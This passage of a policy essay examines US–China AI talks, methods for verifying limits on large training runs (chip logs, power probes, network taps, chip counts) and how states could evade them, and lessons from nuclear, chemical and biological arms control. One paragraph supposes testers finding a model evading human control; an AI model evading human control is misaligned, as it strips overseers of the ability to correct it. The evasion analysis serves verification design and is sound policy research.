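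The November chip rule proved them right about the controls. Their claim that China is gaining the upper hand is much weaker, given how little compute Chinese companies have. But a country that believes it is being held back has good reason to refuse limits that would keep it behind, even if its leaders accept the case for safety. MacCarthy and Schonander's plan is therefore hard to extend. It excludes the subjects China most wants to discuss, and China may demand concessions on them before it agrees to anything stricter than an exchange of views.

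Other disputes could also end the talks, because a small AI dialogue is easy to cancel when relations worsen. In July 2024, China suspended discussions with the United States on arms control and nonproliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Xi raised Taiwan with Trump in September and November.

### Nobody with the authority to carry out a deal

Neither president has a single agency that could carry out a strict agreement, even if both wanted one. Berkowitz reports that U.S. Treasury Secretary Bessent focused on setting up the incident channel when he met Chinese officials before the September summit. But the Treasury doesn't command troops or test models. The Commerce Department licenses chips and tests models through CAISI, the NSA examines some unreleased models, and the Pentagon decides how the armed forces use AI.

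China also divides responsibility for AI among several bodies. The Foreign Ministry led its delegation in Geneva, but the Cyberspace Administration approves AI services offered to the public, and other ministries fund research and direct industrial policy. The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, so a defence minister who receives a call may lack the authority to act on it.

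In an emergency, an American official might call a Chinese diplomat who then has to find out which company or military unit is responsible. Each government could fix this by giving one office the authority to demand information from companies and the armed forces at any hour. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open centres for exchanging messages about nuclear risks, which at least settled whom to contact.

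Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, said in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the September agreements' emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders' personal relationship. Such contacts would matter most after either leader left office.

### Which dangers two governments could reduce alone

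Military escalation is the risk that the United States and China could do the most to reduce on their own, through clear rules for major operations and a working hotline. They would still depend partly on other countries. A faulty warning system in Russia could start a nuclear war, and a clash between China and an American ally could draw in the United States before the two presidents had spoken.

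The two governments could also reduce the danger of losing control of AI while only their own companies are at the frontier. If testers found that a new model was evading human control, the governments could warn each other and stop their companies from building similar ones. But open-weight models are less than a year behind the frontier, so unless Beijing also stopped its companies from releasing weights, developers in other countries could soon lose control of a model they had downloaded.

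The two governments can do less about misuse, since they can't take back the models that criminals already have. But their police can still cooperate against the people who use them. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting describes cooperation against telecom and cyber fraud as productive, and joint drug investigations have led to dozens of arrests in the two countries, according to Global Times. A single successful biological attack could be catastrophic, so for biological weapons it would be much more useful to stop developers from releasing the weights of the most dangerous models, which for now is mainly up to Beijing.

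A deal between the United States and China could increase the risk of domination. They might promise not to use AI to subjugate each other but still use it to dominate everyone else. They could also try to keep other countries from catching up and call this safety policy, and those countries would not be in the talks to question it.

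## Checking compliance: what two rivals can verify and what needs inspectors

A government can't easily tell whether its rival has secretly trained a dangerous model, because training happens inside closed buildings and produces only a file. If such a model might give its owner a lasting lead, neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept a limit on training without verification, a way to check that the other is complying.

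### What there is to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates what a state has declared from what it hasn't. When a state declares a training run, its rival needs to confirm that the run happened as described and that the model passes whatever tests the agreement requires. The rival also needs to make sure that known data centres aren't doing undeclared work and that there are no hidden ones.

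Inspectors would therefore have to find out where the chips are, what they are doing, how large each training run is and how the finished model behaves. Behaviour is probably the hardest to check. A secure area of a chip can run tests approved by both sides while keeping each side's data hidden from the other. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected simple versions of this soon, but warned that the tests were at an early stage. To check how people use a model, inspectors would also have to monitor every copy, which is hopeless once the model's weights are public.

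Many proposals concentrate instead on the size of training runs, which is only a rough guide to danger but is easier to measure.

### Methods of checking and ways round them

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. One layer consists of security features built into the chips. Two more are devices that inspectors attach from outside: network taps, which copy the data chips exchange, and analogue sensors, which measure physical signals such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each layer could verify an agreement by itself if fully developed, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

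Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheater is a state that spends billions of dollars on AI and perhaps billions more on evading inspectors. They want verification to make cheating far harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take over a hundred times as long, though they think weaker methods could help when combined. The last three methods in the table come from their report.

| Method | What it observes | How a state could evade it | How intrusive it is | Whether it works today |
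|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A log of each chip's work | Plant a flaw during manufacture or extract the chip's secret key | Very, unless the logs stay confidential | Basic versions exist, but probably can't resist a state |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Use a hidden link or hide messages in normal traffic | Devices on the cables | Designs only |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical signals | Disguise training as permitted work | Meters outside the chips | Laboratory tests and simulations |
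| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Use a small, loyal team | Little equipment, but staff report on employers | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Employees' answers | Coach employees to lie | Foreign officials question engineers | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Informers' reports, intercepted messages, hacked networks | Ordinary secrecy | Covert | Yes |
| Visits and chip counts | Serial numbers of installed chips | Move chips between visits or never declare them | Inspectors and cameras in the building | Could start within a year |
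| Limits on communication | Data entering and leaving each group of chips | Find training methods that need less communication | Inspectors and cameras, but no access to code | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Re-running declared work | Whether a repeated job gives the reported result | Leave jobs out of the records | Requires code and often the model | Needs a data centre both sides trust |

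Communication limits work because chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a model that answers questions receives and sends only text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still serve users but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. The slow connections would also hinder some legitimate work, such as generating video.

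A chip could also prove roughly where it is. Servers around the world send it a signal, and it signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. But if someone extracts the key, another machine can answer from where the chip is supposed to be. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that this kind of location check would take two to four years to develop.

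*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for treaties were the least mature. It cites an estimate that secure counters of a chip's operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A government that wanted to sign a strict treaty next year would therefore have to rely mostly on people, cameras and cables to check compliance.

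### What the tests found

Training an AI model updates its parameters over and over, so the chips' power use follows a repeating pattern. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took readings once a second from the built-in sensors of nine types of Nvidia chip and identified training with 98.2% accuracy. On the hardest disguised cases, accuracy fell to 43–87%. A state could also make its software report false readings, so the method needs chips that protect their sensors from tampering.

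Inspectors can avoid false readings by bringing their own probe. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and told training apart from ordinary AI use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried to disguise training. Their best disguise mixed small training updates into ordinary AI use, and the detector caught it 48–88% of the time. Adding a check for the brief dip in power during each update raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

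Both detectors learned from examples of training, so they might miss training that a state disguises in a new way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead taught a detector only what permitted work looks like and had it flag everything else. In tests, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, with a median delay of three seconds and one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

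The weak point is the recording of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the other side's chips. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recording used to set the detector's alarm level, the detector missed one kind of hidden training entirely. A routine test with undisguised training would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors would probably need to see the code while they made the recording.

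These probes measured one chip at a time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole data centre, where a large training run makes power use rise and fall about once a second. Two readings a second were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised runs. Over a day, the meter detected at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise, which required 93–267% more compute to train an equally good model. Nobody has tried this in a real data centre, and a large enough battery could smooth the pattern away. The extra compute needed for the disguise might deter a company, but it is far below the hundredfold increase that Scher and Thiergart want as protection against a state.

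Developers that want to prove their honesty have an easier task. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a prototype website where they can submit records of a training run for a cheap automatic check, though the check does not help with runs that nobody submits.

### Looking for one forbidden run

Suppose the United States and China forbid unreported training runs above 10^25 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above this level have high-impact capabilities, and GPT-4 took about twice as many. An Nvidia H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and might manage 40% of that in training. The number of chip-days for a run of that size is

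10^25 / (9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 292,000.

A cheat could use 10,000 H100s for 29 days, or 3,250 for 90 days.

Inspectors would start by counting the world's chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million, or one in 20, unaccounted for. To rule out a hidden stock of 3,250 chips, inspectors would need a count accurate to about one chip in 6,200.

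Each state would then declare its data centres and the serial numbers of the chips in them. Inspectors could check a random sample from that list instead of every chip. If a site had declared 100,000 chips and secretly moved 3,250 elsewhere, inspectors who asked to see 91 of them would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Between visits, they could use cameras at the doors to watch for chips leaving.

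It is harder to show that the 100,000 chips aren't doing forbidden training where they are. Over 90 days, the run would take only about 3% of their time. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chips to calculate how much work an owner could hide from a power meter. The owner can do its declared work more efficiently than inspectors expect and use the saved energy for something else. With power readings alone, inspectors could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format.

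With all the extra checks, including re-running the declared work, the figure fell to 0.059. If the same figure applied to H100s, the site could still hide 4.5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, enough for four forbidden runs.

Inspectors might not be able to detect a training run from the site's total power use. In the simulated data centre, the main training run always used at least 20% of the AI chips' power, but here it would use about 3%. Probes on individual chips would be more sensitive, but the owner could see which chips had them and train on the others, so inspectors might have to put probes on all 100,000. Limiting communication between groups of chips looks more practical, because the run would have to span about 26 groups of 128 chips and the slow connections between them would slow it down.

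### Lower limits and more sites

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, four of which name a size above which they would forbid training. Two chose 10^27 operations, one chose 10^25, and one, a draft treaty, chose 10^24. The choice largely determines what inspectors have to find:

| Limit in operations | H100s for a 90-day run | Approximate power |
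|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 325,000 | 325 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 32,500 | 33 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 3,250 | 3 megawatts |
| 10^24 | 325 | 0.3 megawatts |

Satellites can usually spot a data centre of 10,000 H100s, which uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One automatic classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a determined state might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

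A fixed limit covers less each year because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a model that takes 3,250 H100s today will take about 360 in two years and 40 in four. The limit would have to fall just as fast to keep covering that model. By an older estimate, the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Many of the smaller ones have no AI chips, but inspectors enforcing a lower limit would have to find out which.

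Cheats can also split a training run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100 chips spread over 20 sites. If the split raised the cost by 30%, a determined state could easily afford it. They therefore prefer to track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding secret buildings.

Falling requirements are less of a problem if the agreement covers only frontier models, because the leaders will probably keep training these models in enormous data centres. Inspectors could focus on those sites.

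### What two rivals can do without help

The two governments can use satellites and spies without anyone's permission. They could also agree to let officials from each country count chips in the other. Together these methods might be enough to verify a limit of 10^27 operations, since hiding 325,000 chips would be extremely difficult. With a limit of 10^25, there would be far too many places to search.

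Some of those places are in other countries. Epoch AI estimates that about 18% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is outside both the United States and China. This is equivalent to roughly 3.6 million H100s, over a thousand times as many as the run in the example needs. An American or Chinese company could train a forbidden model in Malaysia or the Gulf, and inspectors could visit only with the host country's consent.

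A complete record of new chips also depends on other countries. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, which makes tracking feasible, but Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's memory makers hold the most important records. Beijing might not trust records that reached it through Washington or Taipei, and Washington would want equally good records from SMIC and Huawei. A neutral inspectorate could collect both sets and check them at the factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if every new chip went straight into a monitored site, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

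A shared inspectorate would save more effort as a falling limit brought more countries under the agreement, and it could report its findings to all of them. National intelligence agencies can rarely do this because publishing their evidence may expose their sources.

### Inspection and secrets

The most convincing checks also reveal the most information. Inspectors need a training job's code and data to re-run it, and Scher and Thiergart warn that this information could become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

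*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would let inspectors check records without reading them. It sits on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world, turns all traffic into hashes (short fingerprints that don't reveal the original data), and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. A glass splitter, which has no electronics to tamper with, gives the owner a copy of the light signal sent to the inspectors, so the owner can check that nothing else gets out.

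Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The owner has to supply the matching data to a sealed facility, which repeats the work and reports only whether it fits. If the owner has misreported a fraction *p* of the records, *k* checks will expose at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With 3,200 checks, the inspectors have a 96% chance of catching an owner who has misreported one record in a thousand, however large the data centre is.

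Nobody has built the device yet, and it would need guards or sensors to rule out a hidden radio or extra cable. The owner could also hide messages in a model's answers, because chips don't always produce the same output when they repeat a job. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips could smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Making the chips' output exactly repeatable would largely solve this, and some developers have made progress on it.

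Power probes don't read code, but Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and even the weights of AI models. A probe that takes millions of readings a second could therefore be a good tool for a spy. A meter on the building's power supply that takes two readings a second probably reveals much less, but it is also easier to fool.

Institutions can also reduce the risk. Baker and colleagues would limit inspections to large-scale computing, have both sides vet the equipment, and require several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that one government couldn't use the inspection system to switch off another's chips. Ansari argues that equipment only needs to reveal tampering reliably, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. That is easier than making tampering impossible, but it works only if governments respond when they find tampering.

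Military computing is the most difficult case. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres out of sensitive military sites, so that inspectors can visit one without seeing the other. Armed forces that rely on AI may refuse, and both governments might prefer to exempt their military sites. But the forbidden run in the example needs only 3,250 chips, which would fit easily inside an exempt base. Metering the electricity that enters each base might be an acceptable compromise. If a base drew no more than one megawatt and had no generators of its own, it could run about 1,000 H100s, and the forbidden run would take nearly ten months.

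## What nuclear, chemical and biological arms control show

Since 1945 rival governments have argued about inspectors, secrets and military sites as they negotiated treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, with very different results. Nearly every country without nuclear weapons now admits nuclear inspectors. By 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had confirmed the destruction of every chemical stockpile that its members had declared. But the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing a treaty that forbade it.

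### Nuclear control before 1968

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to give them up. Its envoy, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the UN under which an international authority would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The Americans would surrender their bombs only once the authority's controls were working, and no country could veto a decision to punish a country for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto, so the plan failed.

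*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that Moscow saw the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The suspicion was reasonable, because if the plan had broken down halfway, the Americans would still have known how to build a bomb, while the Soviet Union would have halted its own project and opened its mines to foreigners. The Soviet Union instead tested a bomb in August 1949. Extreme concentration of nuclear capability produced neither a great-power deal nor a global institution, because the side that was behind preferred to catch up before it negotiated.

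In the 1950s both superpowers began sharing civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. They soon worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to place safeguards on this aid, according to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019). The agency opened in 1957. At first its inspectors could check only the plants and materials that a state had agreed to put under IAEA supervision.

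The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave the superpowers a reason to make deals directly. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, and that August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from a distance. The three governments left out underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes, because they could not agree on inspections. They wrote the treaty themselves, but others joined quickly. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) said on 12 September that more than 90 governments had signed.

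France and China refused to join the ban. China, at least, had reason to feel targeted. According to the Wilson Center's *If one tightens the screw to the limit*, the superpowers hoped the ban would hold back German and Chinese nuclear ambitions.

### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired an 18-nation disarmament committee in Geneva, but they negotiated the treaty in private and presented identical drafts on 24 August 1967, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). American diplomats then asked governments around the world to support it, using the State Department's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

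The draft had no agreed text on inspections and no article on disarmament. Western European countries already inspected one another's nuclear plants through their own organisation, Euratom, and did not want the IAEA to intrude. The Soviet Union distrusted Euratom, whose members all belonged to NATO, and insisted on IAEA inspections. The two sides took months to agree that the agency would have a role. The superpowers set the main terms of the treaty, but Mexico and other states outside the two alliances won improvements, including an article on disarmament.

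Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear material. In return, those members got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. They also gained some assurance that their neighbours would stay non-nuclear.

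Many governments resented this division. Italian officials complained of "second-class status", and Brazil called the treaty an affront to its sovereignty. Romania's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, told his Soviet allies in 1967 that it would "put a wolf in charge of guarding the sheep". Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, answered that the treaty was aimed mainly at West Germany.

Scholars disagree about why the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated so closely to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2015 that proliferation had disrupted both superpowers' alliances, as France drifted away from NATO and China broke with Moscow. The historian Leopoldo Nuti replied on the scholarly forum ISSF that they had given too little weight to Soviet fears of West Germany and to the Soviet Union's growing nuclear parity with the United States. In both accounts, the superpowers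 wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

Coe and Vaynman also explain why a deal between the superpowers was not enough. They had to work together to coerce the most reluctant states, but this was practical only if most countries complied willingly. The NPT was therefore both a great-power arrangement and a global institution. The treaty's benefits and the IAEA's inspections gave most countries a reason to comply, and the superpowers pressured the rest.

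### What it took to make states join

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, modelled how this combination works. Take two neighbouring rivals. If only one builds nuclear weapons, it gains *z* in influence, where *z* measures how intense the rivalry is, and its neighbour loses *z*. Building the weapons costs *c*. If the great powers offer a state benefits worth *a* for joining the treaty and threaten it with a penalty *d* for staying out, it will join if

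*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*.

Suppose that *c* is 2, and that the treaty's benefits and the penalty are worth 1 each. A state joins without further persuasion if *z* is 4 or less. If *z* is 6, it needs another 2, which a superpower can supply through a private deal. If *z* is 15, it needs another 11, and the great powers may lose less by leaving that state out and punishing it than by persuading it to join. A treaty with the same terms for everyone would have to offer every member as much as the most reluctant one needed.

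Real cases fit this pattern fairly well. Mexico and Senegal joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty quickly. South Korea dropped a plan to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for a bomb after the United States threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor and promised to keep its troops in the country. Israel, India and Pakistan never signed the treaty.

India's nuclear test in 1974 used plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, which exposed a gap in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Competition among exporters had helped India's programme, according to the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe, and by the 1970s it seemed likely to help others. In 1975 seven countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on rules for exports. The group closed some of the gap, but only because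 nearly all the important suppliers joined.

Nuclear weapons have spread less than President Kennedy feared. In March 1963 he said he could imagine a world in the 1970s in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have them, as Gard (2012) recalls in *JFK’s Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*. By 1975 six countries had tested one, and Israel probably had some. Nine countries have them today. South Africa also built a few bombs but dismantled them.

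This comparison can't show how much the treaty achieved, because Kennedy was describing a possibility and some governments would have decided against the bomb anyway. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Etel Solingen, who thinks leaders' concern for their own political survival may have mattered more than international constraints. South Korea is better evidence than Kennedy's forecast because it had a plan to build nuclear weapons and dropped it under pressure, though that pressure came from its protector, the United States, rather than from the inspectors.

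Inspectors also missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, an NPT member, which they discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had run it partly at sites they had been visiting. The IAEA then sought wider powers to look for undeclared activity, which many states have granted. It still can't punish violations, so it reports them to the UN Security Council, where the five recognised nuclear powers each have a veto. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

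### Treaties between Washington and Moscow

The United States and Russia began limiting their nuclear arsenals by agreement with each other in 1972, and the IAEA has never policed the size of those arsenals. At first, each country used satellites to count the other's missile silos and submarines. A 1987 treaty abolished their medium-range land-based missiles and let each send inspectors to the other's missile sites.

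New START, the 2010 US-Russian treaty that capped deployed warheads, allowed 18 inspections a year, according to SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses*. The two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons over the treaty's lifetime, according to the American radio station KNAU (2026). These checks gave each side much deeper access to military secrets than the nuclear powers have ever given a global body. Each side accepted them because it got the same access in return.

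New START's limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted only as long as both governments wanted them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine. The American government still concluded that Russia had not gone far above the limits, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, President Putin offered to respect its main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump turned him down, and no negotiations on a replacement are under way, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). If both countries loaded as many warheads as their missiles and bombers can carry, their deployed arsenals could nearly double.

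China's growing arsenal has made a two-party deal less attractive to Washington, which wants Beijing included. China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Trump told Fox News in Shenzhen that the Chinese had asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons in return, which he called "a hard thing".

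The NPT has outlived the bilateral treaties because its members agreed in 1995 to extend it indefinitely, but it still depends on the great powers. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that great-power cooperation underpinned the global system and that growing rivalry is eroding it.

### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons were harder to control in one respect, because thousands of civilian factories handle chemicals that can also be used to make weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and can be turned into mustard gas in one step.

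The United States and the Soviet Union, which held the largest stocks of chemical weapons, reached a deal with each other before the global ban was agreed. In June 1990 President George H. W. Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to stop making chemical weapons, to cut their stockpiles to 5,000 tonnes each by the end of 2002 and to inspect each other's sites. Their accord never came into force, but it helped the talks in Geneva, where about forty states were negotiating a global ban. In 1991 Bush also gave up his demand to keep 2% of the American stockpile until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined the ban.

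The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997. It forbids all its members to have the weapons, so it has no privileged class like the NPT's five nuclear powers. OPCW inspectors can visit both military stockpiles and commercial plants. Members may not sell certain chemicals to countries outside the convention, which gives companies in those countries a reason to want their governments to join.

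The chemical industry helped negotiators work out how inspectors could check a plant without learning its trade secrets. It could cooperate easily because weapons were a negligible part of its business. But inspections are infrequent. Roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection, and before the pandemic the OPCW made about 240 industrial visits a year, enough to visit the average plant once in two decades. Inspectors visit the most dangerous plants more often.

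Syria shows what the inspectorate can do with and without the great powers' support. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the convention, and within a year international teams had removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But Syria had not declared everything, and its forces used sarin again in 2017. After UN and OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian government, Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate.

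### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention began in more favourable conditions than the chemical one. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union then submitted identical draft treaties, as they had for the NPT, and the convention opened for signature in 1972.

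The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within about two years of signing, Soviet leaders created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that secretly developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

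In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the leak but couldn't prove it, and Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Some Soviet participants later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to show that it had ended its own programme.

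An essay published by the American think tank NIPP (2026) predicts that China would cheat on AI agreements as the Soviet Union did on nuclear ones, because American courts would hold American companies to the rules while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored them. The Soviet record is more mixed. When Moscow built a large radar in Siberia that a 1972 treaty on missile defence forbade, American satellites spotted it, and the Soviets eventually admitted the violation and tore it down. They hid a far larger violation, a biological weapons programme, in buildings that looked ordinary from above. How easily a rival could detect cheating probably mattered more than the character of the government.

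States tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. The objection is serious because a small laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe with ordinary equipment and destroy the evidence quickly.

### What varied

| | Nuclear (1968) | Chemical (1993) | Biological (1972) | Frontier AI (2026) |
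|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holders | Five states with tested weapons | Eight states have since declared stockpiles | A few state programmes, some secret | A few companies, mostly American |
| Visibility | Large plants and radioactive materials | Bulky stockpiles, but ordinary factories | Small laboratories | Large data centres, but files that anyone can hide |
| Civilian use | Electricity and medicine | Very wide | Medicine and farming | The main purpose |
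| Great-power interest | Both wanted to keep others out | Both were ready to disarm | Washington had disarmed, Moscow had not | Both want to lead, and both fear accidents |
| Inspectors | IAEA, mainly in non-nuclear states | OPCW, in every member state | None | None |

The great powers' interests explain the difference between the chemical and nuclear treaties better than the number of states that held each weapon. More states had chemical weapons than nuclear ones, yet the chemical treaty is stricter and treats its members equally. By 1990 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union needed chemical weapons for its defence, so they could ban them for everyone, including themselves. They would not give up nuclear weapons, so they settled for keeping other states from getting them.

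The chemical treaty needed a global inspectorate because civilian industry in many countries used chemicals that could also be made into weapons. The US-Soviet accord of 1990 could have shrunk the two largest stockpiles, but it would not have given inspectors access to factories in Germany or India. This supports half of the hypothesis, that the more widely a technology spreads, the less two governments can do without others. But spread doesn't by itself produce a strong institution. Biology was widespread too, and states never agreed on inspectors for the biological treaty.

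### How well the comparison with AI holds

Critics think the nuclear model encourages false hopes for AI governance. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the nuclear system works like an export cartel, which needs something that only its members can supply. Nuclear bombs require plutonium or enriched uranium, but AI has no ingredient that is as easy to control. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers already get them into China, which, according to the essay, will probably learn to make its own in time. AI also has far more civilian uses, and its military value rises gradually, whereas a country's first nuclear bomb immediately changes its strategic position.

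The point about chips is true in the long run but too pessimistic about this decade, since China has only a small share of the world's AI compute, even counting smuggled chips. The point about gradual value holds for most uses of AI, though perhaps not for making a pandemic virus, where good enough AI may suffice.

A bigger problem for the analogy is that AI models can be copied. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so inspectors who find that a state has 80 kilograms know it can make at most about ten. Inspectors who count a state's chips can similarly work out the most models it could train, but not how many people could have a copy of one. Chips do limit how many copies can run at once. A thousand Nvidia H200s could run about a hundred copies of Kimi K3, whoever trained it. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because, as Hatz notes, they give off no radiation.

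Theft would also matter more with AI than it did with nuclear weapons. Soviet spies had obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb by 1945, but the Soviet Union needed four more years to build reactors, produce plutonium and test a copy. A state that stole a frontier model could start using it as soon as it had enough chips. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from the Manhattan Project that rivals would stay close behind even if security were as tight as at Los Alamos, so developers should not leave safety research until the last moment.

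Private companies have a much larger role in AI than they had in the early nuclear programmes. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that the leading laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can write rules. The chemical treaty is a better precedent for inspecting companies, but a limited one, because chemical manufacturers lost almost nothing when states banned nerve gas, whereas an AI company might have to delay or weaken its main product.

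In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson defend the nuclear model. They note that AI runs on physical machines, which need protection much as nuclear plants do, and that the IAEA also deals with civilian uses of nuclear technology in medicine and farming. They most admire the agency's combination of technical skill and political independence. In 2003 the IAEA's director told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, even as the United States was preparing to invade. They also stress that American leadership and the agency needed each other.

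The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had existed for 13 years when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, so it already had trained staff and some credibility. Governments that expect to need AI inspectors in the 2030s would do well to start training them now, even without a treaty to enforce. But the early IAEA learned by inspecting real reactors, whose suppliers made safeguards a condition of sale. An AI agency would learn little unless companies or governments gave it comparable access.

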